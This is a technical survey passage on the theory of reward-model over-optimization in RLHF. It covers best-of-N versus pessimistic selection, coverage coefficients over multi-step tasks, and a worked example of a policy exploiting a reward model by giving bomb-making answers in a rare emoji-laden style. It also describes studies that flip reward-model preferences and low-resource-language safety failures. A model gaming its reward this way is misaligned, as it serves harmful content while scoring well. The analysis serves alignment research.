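They tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, using four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single response from the reference policy. Best-of-N used N = 8,192, and inference-time pessimism used the best β. The standard errors are about 1 point for Phi-3-Mini and 2 for Mistral-7B.

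| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | Mistral-7B, pessimism | Mistral-7B, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +0.9 | −5.6 | +4.2 | −12.1 |
| GEMMA-RM | +5.6 | +4.1 | +25.4 | +22.5 |
| LLAMA-RM | +12.0 | +12.1 | +57.3 | +58.3 |
| ARMO-RM | +12.4 | +13.1 | +53.2 | +63.7 |

With OASST, the smallest and weakest reward model, best-of-N gives worse answers than no selection, and pessimism prevents this. With the stronger reward models, there is little for pessimism to correct, and with ARMO-RM and Mistral-7B it scores about 10 points lower than best-of-N. On one problem that Huang, Block and colleagues examined in detail, ARMO-RM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a correct one, so a large N was safe.

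The comparison also somewhat favours pessimism, because β was tuned but N was not. When N was tuned as well, the two methods performed similarly. The paper attributes this to the task. An answer is either right or wrong, and for a policy that picks among the correct answers in proportion to their reference probabilities, the average and worst-case coverage coefficients are equal. Best-of-N is already close to optimal when these coefficients are equal.

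### The lower bound for a single prompt

No method of selection or training can get around the reward model's errors entirely. Huang, Block and colleagues fix a prompt x, a reference policy and any algorithm. They also fix a number C that is at least 16 and no larger than the highest coverage coefficient of any policy on that prompt. They then prove that there exist a true reward function, a reward model with mean squared error at most ε²(x), and a comparator with coverage coefficient at most C such that

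**regret on the prompt ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²(x))**

In their proof, they choose the true rewards based on the algorithm and do not keep them within a fixed range. But the problem remains even when rewards are bounded. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B 1% of the time each and an ordinary response the other 98%. The reward model gives all three a score of 0.5. The true reward is 0.57 for one of A and B and 0.43 for the other, but the algorithm has no information about which is which.

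The mean squared error is 2 × 0.01 × 0.07², or about 0.0001. A comparator that always gives the better response has a coverage coefficient of 100, so the lower bound is ¼ × √(100 × 0.0001) = 0.025. The actual regret is at least 0.07 in at least one of the two cases, because any preference for A helps in one case and hurts equally in the other, so the algorithm earns no more than 0.5 in at least one of them.

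Rarer responses make this much worse. If the reference policy gives A and B once in a million tries each, their true rewards could be 1 and 0 and the mean squared error would still be only 0.0000005, but the regret could be 0.5. A reward model can therefore have almost no average error on the reference policy's responses to a prompt and still not help choose between a rare excellent answer and a rare disastrous one.

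The bound describes the worst case when only the average error is known, and Huang, Block and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may be too crude a measure. They also assume that the error on the prompt in question is known, but developers usually know only an average over many prompts and may never have measured the error on that one.

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies when a learner can acquire a good enough selection rule from labelled data, if each response is either acceptable or not. Learning is possible exactly when the alignment dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of response pairs for which the reward class allows every possible combination of winners.

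Their result still assumes coverage, because the reference policy must give an acceptable response with at least some fixed probability γ on almost every prompt. If γ is 0.001, it takes about 4,600 draws to have a 99% chance of getting at least one acceptable response. The guarantee is also about the share of prompts answered acceptably, so the failures it permits could all be on the same kind of rare prompt.

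Over-optimization thus comes partly from the algorithm, and a chi-squared penalty can correct that part. The penalty's regret bound on a prompt matches the lower bound up to a constant, so a different penalty cannot reduce worst-case regret much further. A larger reduction requires a more accurate reward model or a reference policy that gives good responses more often.

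## Tasks of many steps: coverage of whole trajectories

The guarantees so far treat a whole response as one action. An agent that books a trip or repairs a program acts many times, and each action changes the situation it faces next. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H, over H steps. Annotators who compare two complete trajectories mark which attempt went better, but not which steps made the difference. The data can also include every step of a good attempt without including any trajectory that combines them.

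### Planning against the least favourable reward

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues from linear rewards to general classes of reward functions. The reward r(τ) can depend on the entire trajectory τ, and the policy can depend on the whole history so far. Each comparison pairs a trajectory drawn from a distribution μ₀ with one drawn independently from a distribution μ₁. The paper's algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function in the class that fits the annotators' choices nearly as well as the best-fitting one. As in the earlier method, it then scores each policy by the least favourable of these functions. A fixed reference distribution of trajectories replaces the reference vector v, and the algorithm subtracts this distribution's expected reward from the policy's expected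 reward.

The guarantee depends on how errors on the recorded pairs carry over to the comparator policy π′. For a candidate reward function r, let e(τ) = r*(τ) − r(τ), where r* is the true reward. The coverage coefficient is

C_pref(π′) = max over r of E[e(τ′) − e(τ_ref)] / √( E[(e(τ₀) − e(τ₁))²] )

or zero if this is negative. Here τ′ comes from the comparator, τ_ref from the reference distribution, and τ₀ and τ₁ form a recorded pair. The numerator is the amount by which r undervalues the comparator relative to the reference distribution. The denominator is the typical error of r on the recorded comparisons.

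Their Theorem 1 assumes that the class contains the true reward and that the learner knows how the environment responds to each action. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ c · C_pref(π′) · κ · √(L/n)

where n is the number of comparisons, c is a constant, L is a logarithm that grows with the size of the reward class and with 1/δ, and κ grows with the range of total reward. The proof uses the general argument for pessimism, with C_pref converting the error on the data into a limit on how far the least favourable function undervalues the comparator.

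If the learner doesn't know how the environment responds, it can estimate the transition probabilities and also plan against the least favourable ones. This adds to the bound a second term that requires the data to cover the comparator's individual states and actions, but not its whole trajectories. Planning against the least favourable function is computationally hard in general, so Zhan and colleagues suggest an approximation that trains a policy and a reward function against each other.

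### How coverage changes with length

If the reference distribution is μ₁, C_pref is at most √C_traj, where C_traj is the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the comparator and its probability under μ₀. Offline reinforcement learning more often uses a per-step coefficient, C_step, which compares the probabilities of each state-action pair at each step. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that C_step never exceeds C_traj. The probability of a state-action pair at a given step is the sum of the probabilities of the trajectories that pass through it, so its ratio cannot exceed the largest ratio among those trajectories.

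However, C_traj can be far larger than C_step. Suppose a task presents the same state at every step, and one of two actions is right. The data-collecting policy picks the right action half the time, independently at each step. For a policy that always picks the right action, C_step is 2, but over 50 steps C_traj is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. A million recorded runs would contain the right action about 500,000 times at every step, but the chance that at least one of them gets all 50 steps right is about one in a billion.

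The table gives C_traj for the policy that is always right, depending on how often the data-collecting policy picks the right action.

| Right action in the data | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,024 | 10¹⁵ | 10⁶⁰ |
| 90% | 2.9 | 194 | 1.4 billion |
| 99% | 1.1 | 1.7 | 7.5 |

Trajectory coverage is therefore a reasonable assumption for short tasks, and for long tasks where the new policy rarely departs from what the recorded agent did. It is a poor assumption if the new policy must act differently from the recorded agent at many steps.

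A simple reward structure can make up for much of this. In the 50-step example, suppose the total reward is the sum of unknown weights, one for each step where the right action is picked. C_pref is then at most 5, while √C_traj is about 34 million. Two random runs differ at about 25 steps, so each comparison provides some information about many weights, and no run has to get every step right.

Per-step coverage is no easier to satisfy than trajectory coverage for plain text, because the state is the text so far. Only one sequence of words leads to each final state, so C_step equals C_traj. The per-step coefficient is smaller only when different histories lead to the same state, as when an agent can reach the same web page by several routes.

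### Every good step but no good run

Zhan and colleagues state in Theorem 2 that per-step coverage is not enough for learning from comparisons of trajectories, even if the reward is a sum of per-step rewards. For any C above 1 and any task length of at least two steps, there are problems with C_step at most C where every algorithm has regret of at least a constant times the smaller of C − 1 and 1. This bound does not depend on the number of comparisons, so more data cannot bring the regret below it.

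Their example has a single state and two actions, and only the last two steps earn any reward. Either action 1 earns 1 point at each of these steps and action 2 earns nothing, or the reverse. The data contain only two kinds of run.

| Last two actions | Total if action 1 is right | Total if action 2 is right | In the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | No |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
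| 2, 2 | 0 | 2 | No |

Both recorded runs earn 1 point whichever action is right, so annotators prefer each of them half the time in both cases. Yet the data contain both actions at both steps, and if the two runs are equally common, C_step is 2. Any policy's totals in the two cases add up to 2, but the best policy for each case earns 2, so the learner loses at least 1 point in one of them. If the learner were given the reward for each step, it could identify the right action after one run.

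For problems with C_traj at most C, Theorem 3 gives a lower bound on regret of order √((C − 1)/n) once n is large, which nearly matches the upper bound in its dependence on C and n. With C = 2⁵⁰, a regret of 0.1 would require about 10¹⁷ comparisons, ignoring constants. When C is at least 2, the recorded agent in the construction takes either action 1 throughout or action 2 throughout, so C_step is as large as C_traj. Theorem 3 therefore shows that the dependence on C_traj is necessary in general, but the evidence that per-step coverage can fail comes from Theorem 2.

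### Results that need only per-step coverage

Two later papers reach a more optimistic conclusion. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) start with trajectories that each have a single overall score and fit a per-step reward model whose sums match the scores. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in any policy's estimated value is at most of order H^(3/2) · √(C_step · log(N/δ)/n), where N is the number of reward functions in the class. They extend the result to preferences and to DPO.

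Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, give a pessimistic algorithm for preferences that needs per-step coverage of only the best policy. With per-step rewards between 0 and 1, its regret is of order H² · √(C_step/n), apart from logarithms, approximation errors and a factor for the comparison model. For H = 50 steps, C_step = 2 and n = 500,000 comparisons, the regret is 5 points out of a possible 50, ignoring constants and that factor.

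Both results rely on a way of converting errors on whole runs into errors under a new policy. Let g be the reward model's error at a single step, and let μ now be the policy that collected the data. In the form that Ren and Xie use, the inequality is

(E_π[sum of g over the run])² ≤ H · C_step(π) · E_μ[(sum of g over the run)²]

In the 50-step example, this limits the expected total error under the new policy to √(50 × 2) = 10 times the typical error on recorded runs. With C_traj instead, the limit would be 34 million times the typical error.

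The inequality requires the data to come from a Markov policy, one that chooses each action from the current state alone. Earlier actions can then affect later ones only through the state. In the example for Theorem 2, the errors at the last two steps cancel in every recorded run, because a run that takes action 1 at one step always takes action 2 at the other. No Markov policy can produce this pattern in a task with a single state. If a Markov policy picked each action half the time at each step, a quarter of its runs would end in 1, 1 and a quarter in 2, 2, and comparing those runs would show which action is right.

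The papers also differ in other assumptions, including one about value functions. A value function estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a state and then following some policy. Learners often compute it backwards, adding an action's immediate reward to the expected value of the next state. This calculation is called the Bellman update. Bellman completeness is the assumption that applying this update to any function in the learner's class gives another function in the class.

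| | Zhan and colleagues | Ren and Xie |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of each pair** | Independent draws from μ₀ and μ₁, which can differ and can link actions across steps | Two independent runs of one Markov policy |
| **Reward** | Any function of the trajectory | A sum of per-step rewards |
| **Value functions** | No assumption | Bellman completeness for every policy and candidate reward |
| **Coverage of the comparator** | C_pref, which can be as large as √C_traj | C_step |

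The upper and lower bounds are therefore consistent. The hard example for Theorem 2 draws both sides of each comparison from the same distribution and uses a reward that is a sum, so the difference that matters is the Markov policy.

Developers can easily violate that assumption in practice. If a developer pools runs from two agents, one that takes action 2 only at the second-last step and one that takes it only at the last step, the pool contains exactly the two uninformative runs. An agent that remembers earlier steps is also not Markov unless the state includes its memory. Including the full history in the state fixes this, but then per-step coverage becomes as demanding as trajectory coverage.

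Annotators could also compare single actions in a given state. Zhan and colleagues analyse this setting and prove a guarantee for a greedy learner under three conditions. The data must cover the states that the best policy visits and the actions it takes there, the alternatives shown to annotators must cover all possible actions, and the best action must usually be better than the others by a clear margin. But the analysis also assumes that annotators judge an action by the total reward that would follow if the agent acted optimally from then on, which is hard for someone who sees only step 12 of a 50-step task.

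### When one mistake spoils the run

A sum of per-step rewards is a poor description of tasks where a single error undoes everything else, such as a command that deletes a database. Ren and Xie study an all-success objective, which gives a run a value of 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. They prove that with n labelled runs, any learner's worst-case expected regret is at least

¼ · (1 − n · 2^(1−H))

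even though C_step is at most 2 and each action has a predictable result. For 50 steps, reducing regret below 1/8 can take more than 2⁴⁸ runs, or about 280 trillion.

The problem resembles a combination lock with 50 binary digits. A random attempt almost always fails, and neither a failed attempt nor a comparison of two failed attempts shows which digits were right. If annotators labelled each step as a success or failure, the problem would be easy.

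The bound is much less worrying if recorded runs usually succeed. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 61% of its 50-step runs, so the labels are informative. The problem arises when the data contain almost no successful runs, which could well be true of a rare emergency that needs a long, unfamiliar sequence of actions.

### When good coverage and the right value functions are not enough

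In a task of many steps, the learner must work out both the rewards and where its actions lead. Working out where actions lead is difficult even if the data record the reward at every step.

Chen and Jiang (2019) noticed that all existing guarantees based on concentrability required more than realizability, which here means that the function class contains the best policy's value function. They conjectured that realizability and all-policy concentrability are not enough for efficient learning. Bellman completeness is a much stronger assumption than realizability. It requires the class to contain the Bellman update of every function in it, so adding a function can destroy completeness, though it never destroys realizability.

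The first negative results used a weaker form of coverage. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved that efficient learning can be impossible even when values are linear in known features and the data vary in every feature direction. This left the conjecture open, because such data may not cover every state that a policy might reach.

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their problems have two actions and an all-policy coefficient of at most 16, and the learner's class contains two value functions, one of which is correct for every policy. Any algorithm still needs at least a constant times S^(1/3) samples to find a good policy, where S is the number of states. With 10¹⁸ states, S^(1/3) is a million. The argument also works for tasks of only three steps.

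The learner makes one real decision, at the start, between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action leads to a known reward of 3/8. The risky action leads to a random state from a hidden subset of a large set of middle states, and the middle states outside that subset are unreachable. Reachable middle states lead either to X, with a reward of 1, or to Y, with a reward of 0. Unreachable ones lead to Z or Y. The learner has to distinguish two scenarios. The table leaves out discounting of future rewards.

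| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unreachable state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of every middle state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Better first action | Safe | Risky |
| Recorded results from middle states (X, Y, Z) | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |

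The data cover all the middle states evenly, including the unreachable ones. The overall shares of X, Y and Z are the same in both scenarios. The data contain no rewards from Z, which satisfies the coverage condition because no policy can reach Z. To tell the scenarios apart, the learner must see the same middle states more than once. For example, a state that has led to X must be reachable, so further visits to it show how often reachable states lead to X. When there are very many middle states, repeat visits are rare.

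Foster and colleagues call this problem over-coverage. If the data contained only reachable states, the learner could count how often they led to X, and a few dozen records would usually be enough. The problem is hard because the data also includes unreachable states, and the learner can't tell which ones they are. Logs from an older version of a program could have a similar effect.

The value functions don't help, because every middle state has the same value within a scenario. Bellman completeness would exclude this example. In scenario 1, applying the Bellman update to scenario 2's value function gives 1/4 for reachable states and 3/4 for unreachable ones, which identifies the hidden subset. A complete class would need a function for every possible subset, so the logarithm of its size, which appears in the usual sample bounds, would grow with the number of states.

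Over-coverage can occur even when every state in the data is reachable. Foster and colleagues' second theorem uses data from a mixture of distributions that real policies produce at particular steps. The number of samples still has to grow either as a power of the number of states or exponentially in the coverage coefficient or the effective length of the task. These data consist of separate transitions, but Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that complete trajectories do not always help. Even with trajectories from a single policy and a coverage coefficient that grows only polynomially with the length of the task, estimating a given policy's value can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with length. This result concerns evaluating a policy rather than finding a good one.

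### Partial coverage with Bellman completeness

All-policy coverage together with Bellman completeness makes efficient learning possible. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that data covering only the best policy can be insufficient, even for a pessimistic learner with a Bellman-complete class, if that class represents only optimal value functions.

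In their example, the learner first chooses between two actions whose immediate rewards differ on average by a small amount Δ. The better action leads through a large group of intermediate states to a good final state, and the other leads through a different group to a bad one. At both final states, the data contain only one action, z, which earns 1 at the good state and 0 at the bad one. At the bad state, one of two unrecorded actions would earn 1 and the other would lose 2.

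An agent that knew everything would earn 1 at either final state, so the optimal value functions assign the same value to both groups of intermediate states. But a cautious learner will pick only z at the end, so its reward depends heavily on which final state it reaches. If it guesses the first action, it loses about ½ on average, even though the optimal policy is well covered, with a coefficient of at most 2.

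The learner could find the right first action from its slightly higher reward, but this takes about 1/Δ² samples. It could also match intermediate states across different records, which takes about √S samples. Liu and colleagues prove that the required number is at least of order

(1/ε) · min{√S, 1/Δ²}

for a regret of ε. With complete trajectories, a similar bound holds, but the minimum also includes 2^H and the bound is smaller by a factor that is polynomial in H.

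This does not contradict Ren and Xie's guarantee, which requires completeness for every policy. The policy that always picks z at the end has a value of 1 in one group of intermediate states and 0 in the other, so a class that is complete for this policy must contain a function that separates the groups.

Liu and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of pessimism. Suppose the data are consistent with two value functions for a choice between actions x and y. Under the first, x is worth 1 and y is worth 0; under the second, x is worth 0.49 and y is worth 0.51. A common method selects the function whose best value is lowest, which is the second, and then takes that function's best action, y. If the first function is correct, this method loses 1. A method that compares the worst case for each action picks x and loses at most 0.02.

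Additional structure can make learning possible again. If the best action beats the alternatives by a clear margin in every state, uncertainty about values is less likely to change the decision. A KL penalty relative to a reference policy also works if it is part of the objective. Up to factors for task length and penalty strength, regret on that objective is then of order √(C/n), where C is the coverage coefficient of the best policy under the penalty. The data must still allow accurate value estimates, for instance through Bellman completeness.

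### Text, tools and live systems

Foster and colleagues' construction depends on random transitions that the learner has to estimate. They point out that when transitions are deterministic, an existing algorithm succeeds with only concentrability and realizability. When a language model writes text without using tools, the only randomness comes from its own choices, and the learner knows exactly what state follows each one. Foster and colleagues' barrier therefore doesn't apply to plain text generation, but the coverage problem for long responses remains.

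An agent that uses tools may not know what will follow its actions. A search engine may return different pages from one day to the next, another person may reply unexpectedly, and a command may affect a live system in ways the agent cannot see. The learner then has to estimate what follows each action, and the value-function barriers become relevant. FREEHAND's version for unknown transitions avoids these barriers by assuming a class of models that contains the true environment. For a web browser or a company's computer network, such a class could be extremely large, and the number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of its size.

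Access to a simulator can help a great deal. Foster and colleagues note that concentrability and a class that contains every policy's value function are enough if the learner can restart the environment from recorded states and try out actions. A developer can often do this with a copy of a code repository, but it is much harder with a customer, a financial market or a power grid.

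## A harmful answer in an unusual form: when low reward-model error is not enough

Before training a policy against a reward model, developers usually check that the reward model's average error on held-out data is low. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study when such a check guarantees a good policy. Their example is a chatbot that users ask for bomb-making instructions. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, and at least one, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji, will be very rare in the training data. A reward model can score an answer in that style highly with almost no effect on its average error, and a policy that maximizes the score will produce that answer.

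### The definition of a safe data distribution

Fluri and colleagues define whether a data distribution is safe for a given true reward function, permitted error ε and permitted regret L. The error is the average absolute difference between learned and true reward on the data, as a fraction of the reward range. They rescale regret so that the best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has 1. The distribution is safe if, for every reward model with error at most ε, any policy that maximizes the learned reward, possibly minus a penalty, has regret below L. A single reward model that violates this condition makes the distribution unsafe, and they call the failure error-regret mismatch.

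Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. A reward model can rate the two equally by scoring the bad response 1 too high or the good response 1 too low. Either mistake adds the probability of the misscored response to the average error, so misscoring the rarer response adds less. The distribution is therefore safe exactly when both responses have a probability above ε. With ε = 0.05, the good response can make up anything between 5% and 95% of the data.

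Fluri and colleagues prove that a list of linear inequalities like these always describes the safe distributions when training has no penalty. Developers can't use the list as a test, because computing it requires the true reward function.

### Full support is enough if the error is tiny

The first result is that if the data distribution gives every prompt-response pair some positive probability, then for any permitted regret above zero, there is an average error small enough to make the distribution safe. This is because the learned reward has to approach the true reward everywhere as the average error shrinks to zero, even on the rarest responses.

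The permitted error depends on how rare that response is. Let D_min be the lowest probability that the data distribution gives to any combination. The distribution is safe if

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of J / range of r) · D_min · L

where γ is the discount on future rewards, which is 0 in a one-step problem, and the range of J is the gap in average reward between the best and worst policies. With one prompt, the two ranges are equal and the condition becomes ε < D_min · L/√2. If the rarest response has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the permitted regret is 0.1, the error must be below about 7 × 10⁻¹¹.

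This condition is close to the best possible. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1, the worst has 0, and a response with probability 10⁻⁹ has 0.9. If the reward model scores the rare response 0.1 too high, it ties with the best, and a policy that always chooses it has a regret of 0.1 even though the average error is 10⁻¹⁰. Fluri and colleagues prove that their bound is never too strict by more than a factor of √2.

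If average error falls as the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, reaching 7 × 10⁻¹¹ takes about 2 × 10²⁰ comparisons, ignoring constants. The rarest text response would also be much less likely than 10⁻⁹. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²³⁵ responses of 50 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most 10⁻²³⁵. The theorem essentially restates all-policy concentrability, because with one prompt the largest coverage coefficient of any policy is 1/D_min.

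### How to build the bad reward model

In practice, a developer wants to know whether the data are safe at a given reward-model error. Proposition 3.3 gives a simple condition under which they are not. Suppose some policy has regret of at least L, and the data assign a total probability below ε to everything that policy does. A reward model could give the maximum reward to everything the policy does and match the true reward everywhere else. Its error would be below ε, because it would be wrong only on a set with probability below ε, and by no more than the full reward range. The bad policy would always earn the maximum learned reward, so an optimizer may select it.

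The table applies this to the bomb request, with made-up probabilities. The emoji answer's score is 2 instead of 1, so that it is strictly higher than the refusal's.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Instructions in plain text | About 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions with emojis for spaces | 1 in a million | 0 | 2 |

The reward model's average error is 0.000002, but a policy that maximizes the learned reward always gives the emoji answer, which has a regret of 1, the worst possible. A test on 10,000 fresh comparisons would have only a 2% chance of including an emoji answer.

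The developer could add emoji answers to the data, but then some other style would be rare. Corollary 3.4 shows that no data distribution is safe if there are at least 1/ε policies with regret of at least L, and no two of them ever do the same thing in the same situation. The probabilities of these policies under the data distribution add up to at most 1, so at least one policy has probability ε or less, and the construction works for that one. With ε = 0.01, a hundred harmful styles are enough, and 20 independent yes-or-no choices about style produce more than a million.

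Fluri and colleagues argue that these conditions are not unusual for chatbots. The corollary does allow the reward model to be wrong about one style and right about all the others, however similar the styles are.

### Training with a penalty

Developers rarely maximize a learned reward without a penalty. Theorem 4.2 covers any continuous, nonnegative penalty. It shows that a data distribution is unsafe if some deterministic policy has the worst possible regret and the data give everything it does a total probability of at most ε/(1 + C). The constant C depends on the task, the permitted regret and the penalty, but not on the data distribution. With a penalty, the false reward for a harmful response must outweigh the penalty as well as beat the reward for the good response. This requires a larger error, so the harmful response must be rarer for the average error to stay below ε.

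Penalized training also has a positive theorem, but its guarantee is weaker. With full support and a small enough error, the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy, provided the reference policy isn't already optimal for the true reward minus the penalty.

In the usual pipeline, the reference policy generates the data and also anchors the KL penalty, so responses it rarely gives are penalized more heavily. Theorem 6.1 shows that a policy optimized with this penalty can still have high regret. The theorem assumes that the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability, and that every prompt has a poor response whose probability is sufficiently low. A response is poor if its reward is below (1 − L) times the best reward plus L times the worst, which is 0.1 if rewards run from 0 to 1 and L = 0.9. Under these assumptions, there is a reward model that predicts annotators'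 choices almost perfectly, yet a policy that maximizes that model's score minus the KL penalty has a regret of at least L. This holds for any distribution of prompts.

The KL penalty is again too weak, because it grows only with the logarithm of an answer's rarity. With β = 0.05, the emoji answer takes half the probability once its learned reward is 0.69 higher than the refusal's, and in the table it is 1 higher. This mistake adds less than a millionth to the reward model's training loss, which is about 0.67 even for a perfect model because annotators' choices are noisy.

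Clipping the learned reward at 1 would prevent the failure in this example because the refusal already scores 1, but it would not always be enough. If the best common answer had a reward of only 0.3, a false score of 1 would still give the emoji answer 57% of the probability.

### Does real training find the worst case?

All these negative results require only that one bad reward model exis, and they do not estimate how likely training is to find it. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this. They treat reward learning and policy optimization as black boxes, and note that deep learning often does better than the worst case. They expect the same to hold for reward learning, and say it "remains to be determined" how far such failures explain errors in practice. They describe their results as "weak evidence" that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes use.

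We have good reason to expect better than the worst case, because a reward model that has learned to detect bomb-making instructions may give them low scores in any style. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) also proves regret bounds under a condition on feature coverage.

Still, real reward models make mistakes of this kind. *reWordBench* (2025) rewrites the inputs of leading reward models in ways that should not change which response is better. Accuracy fell substantially even after small changes, sometimes to well below chance. Training reward models to give paraphrases similar scores made them more robust, including to other kinds of change.

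*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches for such mistakes. One method finds the words that most affect a response's score and has GPT-4o replace them with near-synonyms, repeating this until the reward model reverses its preference. Another adds a sentence to the worse response saying that it is helpful and safe, and adds a warning to the better one. These reversals prove that the errors exist, but they cannot show how common the errors are, because the search continues until it succeeds.

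Deployed models also behave less safely when the text takes an unusual form. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that all the models it tested performed substantially worse in low-resource languages, with Twi and Hausa less stable than Swahili. In one case a Mistral model complied in fluent Swahili with a harmful request. This fits the rare-style explanation, but the request was also in an unusual language, and the comparison doesn't isolate errors in the reward model. Another model, AfriqueQwen, often complied with harmful requests in English, which rarity can't explain.

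In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards with heavy tails, meaning that the probability of very high values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high learned reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, yet are no more useful than it. But the two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring token sequences raised the score from an average of 0.33 to 2.24, but the sequence it found was extraordinarily improbable. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward, at a KL divergence of 13.

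That is some evidence that training had not produced the worst reward models, but it may not hold once optimization begins. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), an attack on a reward model under a KL penalty produced heavier-tailed scores, and a separate "gold" score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 instead, which penalize large probability ratios more, the gold score typically rose and then levelled off. The order-2 Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the average coverage coefficient.

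### An optimizer may never reach the rare answer

The definition of safety also assumes that the policy fully maximizes its objective. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show why this matters. They analyse policy gradient, the standard way to train a language model on rewards. In the simplest case, where responses share no features, each response has a score that determines its probability, and training changes this score at a rate of

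(probability of the response) × (its learned reward − the policy's average learned reward)

In the bomb example without a penalty, the refusal's score initially rises at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while the emoji answer's score rises at 0.000001 × 1.1 = 0.0000011. The refusal therefore gains about 80,000 times as fast, even though its learned reward is lower.

Shang and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the learned and true rewards differ only on a set of responses with a total initial probability of at most

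2δ / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

where Δ is the largest difference in reward and B is the length of the longest feature vector. Then training on either reward gives nearly the same policy up to time T, with no event's probability differing by more than δ. For the emoji answer, with δ = 0.01, Δ = 2 and B = 1, this holds up to a time of about 0.92. By then the refusal's score has risen by less than 0.1, so the theorem covers only the very start of training. The 80,000-fold difference in rates suggests that the real protection lasts much longer.

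The analysis uses a single prompt, a simple class of policies and exact gradients. Its prediction about rare responses had mixed support in experiments. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and tried to predict which reward model would give the best result. Giving less weight to errors on improbable responses did not consistently improve the predictions.

The theory also suggests that ordinary training is more vulnerable to reward-model errors on fairly common answers than on rare ones. If a harmful answer starts out more likely than the best one, even a moderately high score can make the policy settle on it for a long time. A very rare harmful answer becomes a threat if training goes on long enough, or if a procedure searches directly for high scores.

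### What pessimism changes

A chi-squared penalty removes the mechanism behind the negative results in this example. The policy that Huang, Block and colleagues aim for raises a response's probability only in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold λ. As long as a harmful answer's true reward is below λ, its probability can't exceed

π₀(y | x) · |r̂(x, y) − r(x, y)| / β

The numerator is that answer's contribution to the average error. Summing over all the harmful answers shows that their total probability is at most ε/β, however many styles there are and however rare each one is. With ε = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the limit is 2%. Refusals are common, so a reward model with low average error has to score them roughly correctly, which keeps the threshold well above 0. For the emoji answer to have a probability of one half, the reward model would have to score it about 25,000 too high,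 compared with less than 2 under the KL penalty.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee based on the correlation ρ between learned and true reward under the reference policy. For any policy that the reference policy covers,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [learned gain − √((1 − ρ²)(Cavg − 1))]

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. In the bomb example, ρ is 0.99998. Always giving the emoji answer has a learned gain of 3.67 and a penalty of 6.67, so its bound is −3.0, which is also its true gain. Always refusing has a bound of +0.33, so maximizing the bound selects refusal.

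A developer would struggle to set this penalty from data. A sample without any emoji answers would give a correlation of exactly 1, so there would be no penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths. In their language-model experiment, the best chi-squared penalty gave a true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 with a KL penalty, 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 with no penalty. Most of the benefit came from having some penalty, and the difference between the chi-squared and KL results was small compared with the variation between runs.

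Another approach is to choose the reward model pessimistically. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reward model that fits the comparisons well but gives a low score, relative to a reference policy, to the policy that best-of-N sampling produces from it. In the bomb example, the true reward and the bad reward model fit almost equally well, but the best policy scores 1 under the true reward and 2 under the bad model, so this method selects the true reward. On the TL;DR summarization data, the method raised the win rate of best-of-N summaries against human ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. As with other pessimistic methods, the guarantee holds only for comparators that the data cover.

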